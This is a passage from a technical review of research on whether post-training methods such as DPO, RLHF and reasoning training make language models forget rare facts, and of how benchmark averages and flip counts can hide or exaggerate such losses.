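The obscure painter example shows how this could make a rare fact less likely. The calculation treats each town as one token, ignores the upward push on the preferred answer, and has DPO reject one of the ten unlikely places. With η = 1, one step raises the probability of Paris from 0.50 to 0.61 and lowers that of the right town from 0.20 to 0.18. After three steps, Paris is at 0.83 and the right town is at 0.09, even though no rater rejected the right town. For the famous painter, the same first step would raise the right town from 0.60 to 0.72.

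If DPO rejects Paris instead, one step raises the probability of the right town from 0.20 to 0.29, and a second raises it to 0.40, which puts it in first place. The rejected answers in a fixed dataset often come from people or other models, and the model in training may already have given them very low probability. In on-policy training, the model writes the candidates itself, so the rejected answer is more often one it was likely to give, such as Paris. On-policy training should therefore squeeze less, and it may even correct popular mistakes about obscure subjects, provided that the rater recognises them.

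Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 examples from either of two preference datasets. During DPO with fixed data, every kind of response they tracked became less likely, including the preferred answers and rewordings of them, except the text formed by taking the most likely token at each position. The log probability of that text rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. To test their explanation, they also ran SFT on the rejected answers before DPO, so that these answers were no longer unlikely when DPO began. The squeezing weakened, as their account predicts, and ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred the resulting model's responses in up to 69% of comparisons.

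*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes squeezing to rejected answers that are too easy and to a gradient that DPO's own damping often fails to suppress. On that view, squeezing results from particular data and settings, not from preference training in general.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied how training a model to prefer an answer can make that answer less likely, which they call *likelihood displacement*. They trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time, using single-token answers. Even in this simple setting, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

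Razin and colleagues explain this by similarity rather than rank. A model scores each token by comparing the token's vector with its own internal state. DPO moves the internal state along the difference between the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. If the two vectors are nearly alike, as those for "No" and "Never" are, the subtraction leaves little of what they share, and the remainder may point towards something quite different. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training examples with the most similar answer pairs prevented the fall.

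Factual corrections often involve nearly identical answers, such as 1912 and 1913. If likelihood displacement works the same way there, training on a rater's correct preference for 1912 could still make the model less likely to give that answer. In theory, this could affect any precise fact, rare or common. Preference datasets probably contain few questions about any particular obscure fact, so most of the harm to obscure facts would have to come from training on other questions.

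### Interference between stored facts

The parameters that store one fact also help to store others, so an update meant for one question can change the answer to another. Ren and Sutherland give a formula for this. After one small step of size η on a training question xᵤ with answer yᵤ, the log probabilities of all the possible answers to another question xₒ change by approximately

Δ log p(y|xₒ) ≈ −η · A(xₒ) · K(xₒ, xᵤ) · G(xᵤ, yᵤ).

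G is the error on the training question, which sets the direction and size of the update. K measures how much the two questions depend on the same parameters in the same way. A depends on how confident the model already is about xₒ.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate K with a network that reads handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 makes it more likely to answer "4" for other images of a 4 and for some images of a 9, because the two digits look alike. Its answers for images that look nothing like a 4 barely change. They found a similar effect in language models during SFT, where the answer to one training question became steadily more likely as an answer to other questions. They suggest that this causes some made-up answers. For example, a model asked where an obscure painter was born might give a birthplace from a training example about someone else.

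Term A gives a reason to expect rare facts to suffer more. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and training lowers the score of the right one by 0.5 relative to the wrong one. If the right answer had a probability of 0.99, it falls to 0.98. If it had a probability of 0.60, it falls to 0.48, and the model now gives the wrong answer. The same change in score does far more damage when the model starts out less confident, as it often will with rare facts.

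A survey by Badhe and colleagues takes the interference argument further. Language models appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features must overlap. The survey cites theoretical work by Liu and colleagues, who find that rare features overlap the most, and it concludes that updates for frequent features easily overwrite them. If so, rare facts would start out weaker and also be disturbed more. But this account describes how models store features during pretraining, and it doesn't establish which features later training disturbs most.

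There are also reasons to think that post-training damages popular facts more than rare ones. Badhe and colleagues themselves place frequent patterns in the principal directions of a model's internal space, and if post-training mainly changes those directions, it will disturb the popular facts that rely on them. Post-training data probably also mentions famous people and places more often than obscure ones. An update on one question about Dante could change many parameters that other facts about Dante depend on, and almost none that facts about a minor painter depend on. But training on Dante might equally reinforce what the model knows about him. How often a fact appeared in pretraining is not enough to work out K, so K has to be measured.

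### A simple model of which facts flip

A toy model makes the disagreement easier to see. Let a fact's *margin* m be the amount by which the model's score for the right answer exceeds its score for the best wrong one. Suppose that training adds a random disturbance to the margin, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The fact flips if the disturbance is negative and larger than m, which happens with probability

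P(flip) = Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The numbers that follow are only illustrations, since nobody has fitted them to a real model.

If popular facts have a margin of 4 and rare facts a margin of 1, with σ = 1 for both, about 0.003% of the popular facts flip, compared with 16% of the rare ones. In this simplest version of the claim, training treats every fact the same way, and rare facts are lost first because their margins are smaller.

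Now suppose that training disturbs popular facts more, with σ = 3 for them and σ = 0.5 for rare ones. With the same margins as before, 9% of the popular facts flip but only 2% of the rare ones, because the flip rate depends only on the ratio m/σ. Popular facts have four times the margin in this example, so they flip more often whenever training disturbs them more than four times as much. Some fine-tuning experiments have found that popular facts are more vulnerable.

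The assumption that rare facts have smaller margins could also be wrong. A fact's margin depends on the strongest wrong answer as well as the right one. Canberra is well documented as Australia's capital, but Sydney is a strong competing answer because it appears so often in text about Australia. An obscure fact with a distinctive answer may have no strong competing answer. So among the facts a model knows, frequency could predict margin much less well than it predicts whether the model knows a fact at all.

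The amount of training affects how visible the order is. With the same margins of 4 and 1, raising σ from 1 to 4 for both groups gives flip rates of 16% for popular facts and 40% for rare ones. The gap in percentage points is larger than before, but rare facts now flip only two and a half times as often as popular ones, down from thousands of times as often. As σ grows further, both rates approach 50%. If rare facts go first, the relative difference should be clearest after light training, and an experiment that changes the model drastically may find losses nearly everywhere.

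In the toy model, if the scores are log probabilities and each answer is a single string, sharpening the distribution by raising it to the power γ multiplies every margin by γ. Positive margins stay positive, so the top answer does not change. With γ = 2, a rare fact's margin grows from 1 to 2. If training then adds the same disturbance with σ = 1, the chance of a flip falls from 16% to 2%. The preference for typical text makes some right answers rarer in random samples, but it could also protect the facts that the model already ranks first.

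The toy model leaves out training that teaches a model to abstain when its confidence is low, because margins measure only which answer the model ranks highest. Such training would make the model stop answering questions about rare facts first, even if no margin changed. For questions the model does try to answer, theory alone does not determine whether rare facts are lost first. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can measure margins before post-training, but measuring the size of the disturbance, and whether it differs between rare and popular facts, requires comparing the same facts in the same model before and after.

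## Why benchmark averages can miss the loss of rare facts

Developers usually compare a model's average scores on a standard benchmark before and after training, and rarely check individual facts. The average can rise even when the model loses much of what it knew about obscure subjects. For example, a test might have 900 questions about popular facts and 100 about rare ones. Before a training stage, the model gets 80% of the popular questions and 30% of the rare ones right, for an average of 75.0% (720 + 30 correct answers out of 1,000). Afterwards it gets 82% and 18% right, for an average of 75.6% (738 + 18). The average has risen although the model has lost at least 12 of its 30 correct answers about rare facts.

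Suppose a test has 900 questions about popular facts and 100 about rare ones, and training raises accuracy on the popular questions from 80% to 82% but lowers it on the rare ones from 30% to 18%. The average still rises by 0.6 points (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 12), and it would fall only if rare questions made up more than a seventh of the test. Even if popular accuracy had stayed at 80%, the average would have dropped by only 1.2 points, less than the standard error of about 1.4 points for a test of this size. Reporting the rare group separately would help, but 100 questions is a small sample, and the fall from 30% to 18% is only about two standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent.

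### What the tests ask, and how

MMLU, one of the most widely reported benchmarks, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. Most exam material also appears in textbooks and revision notes, so a model has probably seen it many times. TriviaQA consists of open-ended quiz questions, and quiz writers tend to choose facts that some contestants will know. Kandpal and colleagues found that some of its questions have only ten or so relevant pretraining documents, but a loss on those questions shows up only if someone groups the results by the number of relevant documents. The subjects in PopQA are far more obscure, and its scores can move in the opposite direction to MMLU's after the same training.

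Guessing also raises scores on multiple-choice benchmarks. With four options, a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random scores k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 40% therefore means that it knows 20% of the answers and has guessed another 20% correctly. When the model forgets a fact, it still has a one in four chance of answering correctly, so its score falls by less than the share of answers it has lost.

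Guessing can flip answers from right to wrong even when the model has lost no knowledge. Suppose a model scores 40% on four-option questions about rare facts, and after training it guesses afresh wherever it guessed before. Three quarters of its lucky guesses turn wrong, which flips 37.5% of the answers it had right. Just as many unlucky guesses turn right, so the score stays at 40%. On questions about popular facts, where the score is 80%, the same process flips about 6%. Rare facts would seem six times as fragile as popular ones, although the model's knowledge had not changed. Real models probably repeat some of their guesses, which would make the effect smaller, and some comparisons of released models adjust their flip counts for chance.

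Recognising an answer is also easier than recalling it. In the earlier example of the obscure painter, sharpening lowered the model's chance of naming the right town from 20% to 13%. But suppose a multiple-choice question listed the right town with three of the ten unlikely places and left out Paris. The right town would still be far more probable than any of those three after sharpening, so the model would probably choose it both before and after, and its score would not change.

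Better instruction-following can hide losses on open questions too. A base model may respond to a question by writing more questions, which earns no credit even if it could have produced the right answer. Even when a model does answer, its accuracy can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) put the PopQA questions to DeepSeek-V3, an open model that had already been through post-training. With no training between runs, it got 43.0% right when the prompt asked for the bare answer, 50.5% when the prompt also asked for an explanation, and 56.9% when the prompt told it to work through related facts first.

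If a training stage erased a fifth of the facts DeepSeek-V3 could reach with the third prompt, but also taught it to work through related facts without being told to, its score on the plain question would rise from 43.0% to about 45.5%. The training would look like an improvement. Training that made a model answer more tersely could lower its score and look like forgetting. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues criticize standard factuality tests for treating all errors alike. They find that many errors previously attributed to missing knowledge were failures to recall facts the model had encoded.

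### How counting flips can exaggerate the loss

Researchers can get around the averaging problem by recording the answer to each question before and after training and counting flips from right to wrong. But this method makes rare facts look more fragile than they are. Language models usually sample their answers, so a model with a weak grasp of a fact will get it right on some tries and wrong on others. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time. A researcher asks once, gets the right answer and counts the fact as known. If the researcher asks the same model again, with no training in between, it will be wrong half the time, and each wrong answer will count as a flip.

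Suppose an experiment takes the questions a model answered correctly before training and counts how many it gets wrong afterwards. Even if training changed nothing, a fact the model answers correctly half the time will flip 50% of the time, while one it answers correctly 95% of the time will flip only 5% of the time. If most rare facts are like the first and most popular facts like the second, rare facts will appear to be lost up to ten times as often. Plain accuracy doesn't have this problem, because it also counts the questions the model got wrong the first time.

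In a group of facts that the model answers correctly with different probabilities p, the expected flip rate without any training is

Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p.

Suppose a model answers half the rare facts correctly with probability p = 0.9 and the other half with p = 0.3. Of the facts it gets right on one test, it will miss an average of 25% on the next, even if training has changed nothing. Counting only facts that it gets right three times out of three lowers this to about 12%. But a fact with p = 0.3 meets that standard less than 3% of the time, so it excludes nearly all the facts the model answers less reliably, which training seems most likely to disturb.

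It is better to ask every question many times, both before and after training, and to run the untrained model again as a control. If training changes a fact's probability from p to p′, subtracting the control's flip rate from the trained model's leaves

Σ p(p − p′) / Σ p,

which is the average fall in reliability, weighted towards the facts that the model knew better. It is zero if training changed nothing. Counting gains helps as well. Random variation produces as many gains as flips on average, while a real loss produces more flips than gains.

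Some experiments always take the model's most likely next token instead of sampling. Rerunning the original model as a control then produces no flips, but almost any change to the parameters can reverse the order of two nearly tied answers. A more informative control would be a copy of the model trained for the same amount on unrelated, neutral text.

The same bias can exaggerate gains. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning improves recall of facts that Qwen3-8B, another post-trained open model, had got wrong in three separate runs. A model that answers a question correctly one time in five has a 51% chance of failing three times in a row, so we should expect some correct answers on a later run even without training. The effect was probably small here, because after SFT on the same training data the model answered only 0.96% of the test questions correctly,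 compared with 10.1% after reinforcement learning.

### Deciding which facts are rare

Any comparison of rare and popular facts also depends on how the researchers tell them apart. That choice matters a lot for a fact like Josh Allen's donation of $200 to the children's hospital in Buffalo for each of his touchdowns in 2019, which researchers could test by asking which hospital received the money. The last column of this table is based on judgement rather than measurement.

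| Measure | What it counts here | How it would probably classify the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Page views of the subject | Visits to Allen's Wikipedia article | Common |
| Links | Wikipedia articles that link to Allen's | Common |
| Wikidata statements | Statements about Allen in Wikidata | Common |
| References to the answer | Other facts that have the hospital as their answer | Rare |
| Joint document count | Training documents that mention both Allen and the hospital | Possibly common |
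| Count of documents that state the fact | Training documents that report the $200 donations | Rare |

The first three measures describe Allen, who is famous. The joint document count is closer to what a researcher wants, but it would include news stories about Bills fans who donated to the hospital in memory of Allen's grandmother, even stories that don't mention the $200. Only the last measure counts the right thing, but it requires the training text and a way to check what each document says, which is hard to do for thousands of facts.

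Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared page views with true counts of names in the 7.4 trillion tokens of text behind the OLMo 3 models. They sampled people, places, organisations, works of art and products from Wikidata, and kept the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent of each type. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation between page views and true counts averaged 0.755 across all entities, 0.408 among the frequent ones and 0.101 among the rare ones. For rare people, it was 0.003.

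The design probably exaggerates this contrast. Leaving out everything between the two extremes raises the overall correlation, and correlations tend to be lower within a narrow band than across the full range. Still, page views seem good enough to separate famous subjects from obscure ones, but nearly useless for ranking the obscure ones. This is a problem for studies that divide the tail into finer bands or use page views to estimate how often a fact must appear in training for a model to learn it. For example, *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) treats PopQA's page views as roughly proportional to frequency when it estimates the threshold above which models learn a fact.

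One problem is that page views follow the news. *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web* (2021) reports that the article on Nipsey Hussle, an American rapper, had 5.7 million views in April 2019, just after his murder. Half of all English Wikipedia articles had fewer than 42 views that month. A few dozen extra readers would move one of these articles far up the ranking without changing how often its subject appears in training text.

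Links change more slowly than page views, but they measure something else. *Connecting every bit of knowledge* (2016) studied the network formed by the first link in each Wikipedia article. Among the thousand articles ranked highest by position in this network, those with more page views did not tend to rank higher. A simple count of incoming links might match page views better. Counts of Wikidata statements partly reflect volunteers' work and automated imports, so an obscure politician whose details came from an official database could have a longer entry than a better-known musician.

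In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure a fact's popularity by its answer. They built a graph of 432,562 facts about roughly 100,000 entities, and count a fact as popular if many other facts in the graph have the same answer. This count correlates positively with page views and with how often the entity's name appears in English Wikipedia. But as they acknowledge, it describes the entity rather than how often anyone has stated the whole fact. An almost unknown painter's birth in Paris is therefore popular by this measure but rare by PopQA's, which uses page views. A model could also answer correctly just by guessing Paris. So when one experiment finds that rare facts are fragile and another finds that popular ones are, the same facts may count as rare in one and popular in the other.

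### What averages showed about early aligned models

The first reports on the alignment tax relied almost entirely on averages and broad benchmarks. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared Anthropic's models before and after RLHF on seven tests, including MMLU and TriviaQA. Small models got worse on average. The two largest, with about 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and performed about the same when it contained some. They concluded that, for large models, the answer to whether alignment training harms abilities seemed to be "an almost-categorical no".

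The two largest RLHF models beat their base models on every test except TriviaQA. Five of the other six tests were multiple choice, and the sixth asked for the last word of a story passage, so TriviaQA was the only test that required a model to produce facts from memory. It counted for one seventh of the average. This result is suggestive, but it isn't evidence that the models lost rare facts in particular, because Bai and colleagues did not sort the TriviaQA questions by frequency. Format could also explain some of the result. They warn that RLHF narrows a model's range of outputs, and that a rigidly formatted test may then accept only answers that the model has become very unlikely to give.

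OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores for the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 on the multiple-choice sections of 28 exams. The average was 73.7% for the base version and 74.0% for the RLHF version, and OpenAI took this to mean that post-training had not substantially changed what the model could do. But individual scores fell on 15 exams and rose on 13, with changes ranging from −13.3 points on AP Microeconomics to +13.4 on AP Chemistry (both exams for US high-school students).

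Most of that movement could be noise. Each of these two sections has about 60 questions, so a change of 13 points is only eight answers. OpenAI also sampled the model's explanations with some randomness and ran each final exam once, so we can't tell how much the scores would have varied without any training. The more specialised exams show no clear pattern either. Scores on three sommelier exams rose by 1.7 to 3.0 points, while the score on a self-assessment test for doctors fell by 3.2. OpenAI did not compare the two versions on free-response questions, which would have tested recall, because the RLHF model's ability to follow instructions would have given it an unfair advantage.

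In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) found clear drops in benchmark scores during preference training. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on example conversations and then trained it on the preference data from Bai and colleagues. In each round, the model wrote several responses to a prompt and learned from the one the reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, scores for translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on what they call common-sense questions, which include school science, rose and then fell.

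These losses are weak evidence about stored facts. A reading comprehension test supplies a passage that contains the answer, and a translation test supplies the sentence to translate. The common-sense questions were multiple choice, and none of the tests required the model to recall facts about named people or places without help. Lin and colleagues also measured the alignment tax relative to the model after SFT, so their measurement excludes any facts lost during SFT.

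None of the three papers sorts questions by how often the facts appear in pretraining text, or reports how many answers changed between right and wrong. A large loss of rare facts would fit their results about as well as no loss. For instance, if a tenth of GPT-4's exam questions had been about rare facts, accuracy on those could have fallen by 12 points while accuracy on the rest rose by 1.7, and OpenAI would have reported the same 0.3-point improvement.

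## Released models compared question by question, before and after post-training

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted flips and gains in almost 30 pairs of open models. Each pair consisted of a released model and the model its developers had trained it from. They split public benchmarks such as MMLU (12 according to the main text, 18 according to the appendix) into close to a hundred subject tests, then sorted those into groups such as common sense, mathematics and knowledge.

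With N questions, they calculate

F = (number right before and wrong after) / N,

G = (number wrong before and right after) / N.

F is the share of flips and G the share of gains. Accuracy falls by exactly F − G, so it can hold steady while many answers change. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, is a clear case. On subjects such as history, law and geography, 5.3% of the answers flipped between the base model and the assistant version, and 5.6% changed from wrong to right. Accuracy barely moved, although about one answer in nine had changed. (These figures already include a correction for guessing.)

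### Correcting for lucky guesses

Most of the questions are multiple choice, so some flips are only lucky guesses that turned unlucky the second time. To estimate how many, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. Guesses are then wrong k − 1 times for every time they are right, so a model with accuracy a must have guessed correctly on a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions. Multiplying this by the error rate after training gives the expected share of chance flips:

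C = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) · (1 − a_after).

They subtract C from F and replace any negative result with zero. The same expression gives the expected chance gains, which they subtract from G.

Harmon and colleagues give a worked example with four options, in which accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and 10% of all answers flip. Before training, the model gets 20% of the questions wrong, so its lucky guesses make up 0.20/3, or 6.7%. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 30% gives 2%, and subtracting that from the 10% leaves a corrected figure of 8%. But both the 2025 preprint and the version published at ICLR in 2026 give about 6%. The mistake is in an illustration, so it probably doesn't affect the results.

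The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. C uses the error rate across all questions, which assumes the model is as likely to miss a question it had guessed at before as any other. But if a model didn't know an answer before training, it usually won't know it afterwards, and a fresh guess among four options will be wrong 75% of the time, not the overall 30%. In the worked example, the 6.7% of lucky guesses could produce 5 points of flips, but the formula removes only 2.

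The correction therefore removes only part of the false difference between rare and popular facts that arises when a model guesses afresh after training. If the model knows a share q of the answers and training changes none of them, the flips that remain are

q(1 − q)(k − 1)/k².

With four options, this comes to at most 4.7 percentage points, when the model knows half the answers. The calculation for two sets of questions goes as follows:

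| | Questions about rare facts | Questions about popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before and after | 40% | 80% |
| Answers the model knows | 20% | 73% |
| Flips from fresh guesses | 15 points | 5 points |
| Correction C | 12 points | 1.3 points |
| Flips that remain | 3 points | 3.7 points |
| Flips that remain, as a share of known answers | 15% | 5% |

Rare facts would seem three times as fragile even after the correction, although the model had lost nothing. The correction also misses facts that a model has lost but still guesses correctly.

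Harmon and colleagues checked their correction against a stricter count that included only questions on which two runs of the same model agreed. They could do this because they sampled the answers with some randomness and ran every test at least three times. The two measures correlated closely across the subject tests and showed the same overall trends. This is good evidence that answers really do flip more in some subjects than in others, but weaker evidence that the absolute figures are right.

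### Assistants compared with their base models

Turning a base model into an assistant causes low to moderate forgetting by the standard of Harmon and colleagues, who call a flip rate below 10% low and one between 10% and 20% moderate. Across all subjects, the corrected rate was 8.5% for the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, 8.2% at 7 billion, 8.0% at 14 billion and 6.7% at 32 billion. It was 10.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Gains were about as large as these losses or larger, especially in mathematics. Harmon and colleagues note that this is far less forgetting than most earlier experiments found when fine-tuning models on one task after another.

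This stage is called instruction tuning, but Alibaba and Meta also trained these assistants on preferences. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of all the post-training and can't show which part caused an answer to flip.

The overall rates hide large differences between groups of questions. Harmon and colleagues report spikes in two groups, which they call Culture and Knowledge, and they also conclude that flips tend to decrease as models get larger. Here are the corrected flips for Qwen2.5, as percentages of all questions in each group:

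| Group | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 7.0 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Science and technology | 6.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Liberal arts | 8.7 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Culture | 11.7 | 16.5 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| Knowledge/QA | 6.8 | 15.0 | 23.4 | 15.3 |

The benefit of size holds in the first three rows but not in the last two. In the Knowledge row, the rate more than triples between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and at 32 billion it is still more than double the 3-billion rate. Sampling noise can't explain this, since the standard deviation between runs was at most 1.9 points. Leftover guesses are also too few to explain it, though they could account for most of the common-sense flips at the larger sizes. Qwen2.5-Coder, a version for programming, shows a similar rise in the Knowledge group, from 12.6% at 3 billion parameters to 17.6% at 32 billion.

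F is a share of all questions, so it can be higher for larger models simply because they have more knowledge to lose. Harmon and colleagues separately estimate how many answers each base model really knew. Dividing the flips by that estimate gives something closer to the quantity in the claim, the chance that a model gets a question wrong after training if it knew the answer before. The results are roughly 14%, 26%, 30% and 22% for the Knowledge group as model size increases, and 11%, 9%, 5% and 5% for common sense. So starting with more right answers does not fully explain why the larger models flipped more of the Knowledge questions.

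### What the Knowledge group contains

This is weak evidence that assistants forget facts while keeping their common sense, because the Knowledge and Culture groups only partly test factual recall. The Knowledge group combines two parts of MMLU, "miscellaneous" and "global facts", with a test of counting the objects in a list and a reading test whose passages contain the answers. The Culture group has two tests, one asking whether a sentence about sport is plausible and the other asking which film someone would probably like, given others they enjoyed. Most of MMLU's factual exam questions, on subjects such as medicine, geography and world history, are in the science and liberal arts groups, which had few flips, and fewer still in larger models. These questions mostly cover well-documented textbook facts, so the result fits the claim that common knowledge survives, but it doesn't show what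 happens to rare knowledge.

Another of the paper's comparisons suggests that the models still had many of the missing answers. The s1.1 models are Qwen2.5 assistants that researchers trained further on a small set of worked reasoning examples. In the Knowledge group, the estimated share of answers known changed as follows:

| Size | Base model | Assistant | s1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 58.4% | 52.5% | 59.3% |
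| 14B | 76.9% | 57.9% | 69.0% |
| 32B | 69.4% | 61.3% | 71.2% |

At 7 and 32 billion parameters, s1.1 did slightly better than the original base model. At 14 billion, it recovered more than half of the drop. A few reasoning examples are unlikely to have retaught the models that many facts. More likely, the assistants had become worse at retrieving answers they still stored, or at counting and reading, and longer reasoning helped. These are group totals, so the questions s1.1 got right may not all be the ones the assistant had lost.

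The prompts are another possible cause. The base models' prompts included several worked examples to show the format. The assistants' prompts had no examples and included instructions to think step by step and finish with a single letter. On MMLU, the base models answered without writing out their reasoning. Some flips between a base model and an assistant may therefore come from the change of prompt, which would affect counting and reading tests as well as factual ones.

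Harmon and colleagues found apparently large losses when they used the assistants' prompt to test base models specialised in programming and mathematics, but these losses mostly disappeared once the models were given worked examples. The programming models had often buried the right answer in code. The paper acknowledges that its measure may be counting failures of recall, so some of the flips may be facts that the model still encodes.

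### Training for reasoning

Harmon and colleagues also compared models before and after training on reasoning tasks, which used SFT on worked solutions, reinforcement learning, or both. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model Alibaba built from the Qwen2.5 base model, had a flip rate of 5.4% overall, 13.2% in the Knowledge group and 3.1% in liberal arts. This pattern is close to that of the ordinary 32-billion-parameter assistant, although QwQ gained far more in mathematics.

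When the starting model was already an assistant, both models got the same type of prompt, so the comparison is cleaner. In these cases, training on small sets of examples did little harm. The s1.1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters flipped 7.7%, 5.3% and 3.9% of all answers, respectively. Results varied widely with larger training sets, from 1.3% for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, to 28.8% for OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason about code flipped 17.7%.

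Much of the apparent damage in the code model may be due to answer format. It sometimes answered with a number when the question asked for a letter, and other code models put their answers inside Python programs. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues had another language model pick out the intended answers from the responses. This made the extreme cases less extreme, but the overall trends remained.

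They found no systematic difference between SFT and reinforcement learning, and suggest that the range of subjects in the training data matters more. Models trained on narrow data had more flips, particularly in Culture, liberal arts and Knowledge. This result is tentative because the models also differed in starting point, size and amount of training. Averaging the parameters of the earlier and later models did not reliably reduce the flips.

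None of these comparisons isolates preference or safety training, and none sorts questions by how often the facts appear in pretraining text. The finding that post-training changes many more answers than the averages suggest is fairly solid. Researchers could partly test whether the changed answers concern rare facts by using the records of individual answers that Harmon and colleagues released. They would still have to account for the selection bias that makes weakly known facts look fragile when changed answers are counted.

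### An earlier count of lost facts

In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) had already counted losses fact by fact in BERT, a small Google model of an older kind that fills in missing words instead of writing text. They tested it with sentences such as "The capital of Germany is [MASK]". BERT had to fill the blank without a list of options, which tests recall more directly than most of the benchmarks in Harmon and colleagues' comparison.

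BERT processes a sentence through 12 successive layers. Wallat and colleagues trained a separate decoder to read out a word from each layer. They counted a fact as known if any layer gave the right answer, and as forgotten if some layer gave it before fine-tuning but none did afterwards. This is a stricter test for forgetting than checking the final output, because a fact that disappears from the last layer but survives in an earlier one doesn't count as forgotten.

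They compared BERT with versions fine-tuned on different tasks. The table gives the percentage of BERT's known facts that each version forgot, for three of the four test sets:

| Fine-tuning task | Details of people's births and deaths (Google-RE) | Facts across 41 relations (T-REx) | General concepts (ConceptNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding answers in a passage (SQuAD 1.1) | 68 | 63 | 40 |
| The same, with some unanswerable questions (SQuAD 2) | 70 | 56 | 40 |
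| Filling in words in SQuAD passages | 45 | 21 | 15 |
| Filling in words in web passages (MS MARCO) | 72 | 43 | 26 |
| Ranking web passages (MS MARCO) | 58 | 33 | 23 |

Averaged over all four test sets, the versions lost 24% to 55% of BERT's factual knowledge. They also learned new facts, equal to 16% to 31% of the original total.

The two versions trained to fill in words lost facts even though they became better than BERT at predicting missing words in Wikipedia text. The losses were therefore not simply due to the models getting worse at filling in blanks, and the format problem that complicates comparing assistants with base models is much smaller here.

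Every version lost the largest share in Google-RE, which asks for dates of birth and places of birth and death, such as the birthplace of Eyolf Kleven (Copenhagen). Such facts are probably rarer in text than many of those in T-REx, which include the capitals of countries. This seems to support the claim, but there are at least two other explanations. Selection bias could be worse for Google-RE, because BERT's last layer answered only 10% of its questions correctly, compared with 29% for T-REx. Fine-tuning may also have refreshed more of the T-REx facts. Wallat and colleagues found the subject and answer together in an MS MARCO passage for 38% of the T-REx facts, but only 1.9% of the Google-RE facts.

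The ConceptNet results don't fit a simple rule that models first lose the facts they know least well. BERT's last layer got only 15% of those questions right, about half its score on T-REx, yet every fine-tuned version forgot a smaller share of the ConceptNet facts than of the T-REx facts. General concepts such as "rocks are solid" may come up often during fine-tuning, or may depend less on any one association. Wallat and colleagues did not sort the facts by frequency, and none of their fine-tuned versions went through preference or safety training.

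### Cultural knowledge and other languages

Harmon and colleagues' Culture questions are in English and cover sport and films, so they can't show whether post-training damages knowledge of local customs or recall in a language with little text online.

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) compares a model before and after training, though it measures behaviour more than knowledge. Han trained Qwen3.8-27B, which already behaved as an assistant, on 519 Korean examples to give short, plain answers. The median answer shrank from at least 1,329 characters to 152. Han then checked two behaviours that the training had not aimed to change: how often the model gave warnings that a Korean industry rule sets out for investment advice (for example, that customers may lose the money they invest), and how often it declined to answer questions about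 people when it had too little evidence.

Software that searched the answers for the investment warnings found them in 27.6% of the required places before training and 6.1% afterwards. When Han told both models how long their answers should be, the gap of about 22 points shrank to between 3 and 5 points at 400 or 800 characters, and there was no clear gap at 100 or 200. Brevity was enough to reproduce most of the loss, so the model may not have forgotten this specialist piece of Korean knowledge, although Han does not say that brevity was the cause. The data are also in some doubt, because the stored records are not enough to confirm which model produced which answers in the original comparison.

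A recall test that checks free text for specific details could likewise score a short answer as forgetting. The generic style that Badhe and colleagues blame for lost rare knowledge could also come from brevity, even if no knowledge was erased.

The wording of the training examples also affected how often the model answered. Han trained other copies on the same 519 prompts, but with the long original responses instead of the short ones. On questions with too little evidence, the copies trained on short responses answered 0.8 percentage points more often than the starting model on average, and the copies trained on long responses answered 1.5 points less often. These shifts are small, and two of the three increases were too small to distinguish from zero on their own. But on a factual test, a similar change in how often a model abstains would add some flips or gains even if its knowledge stayed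 the same.

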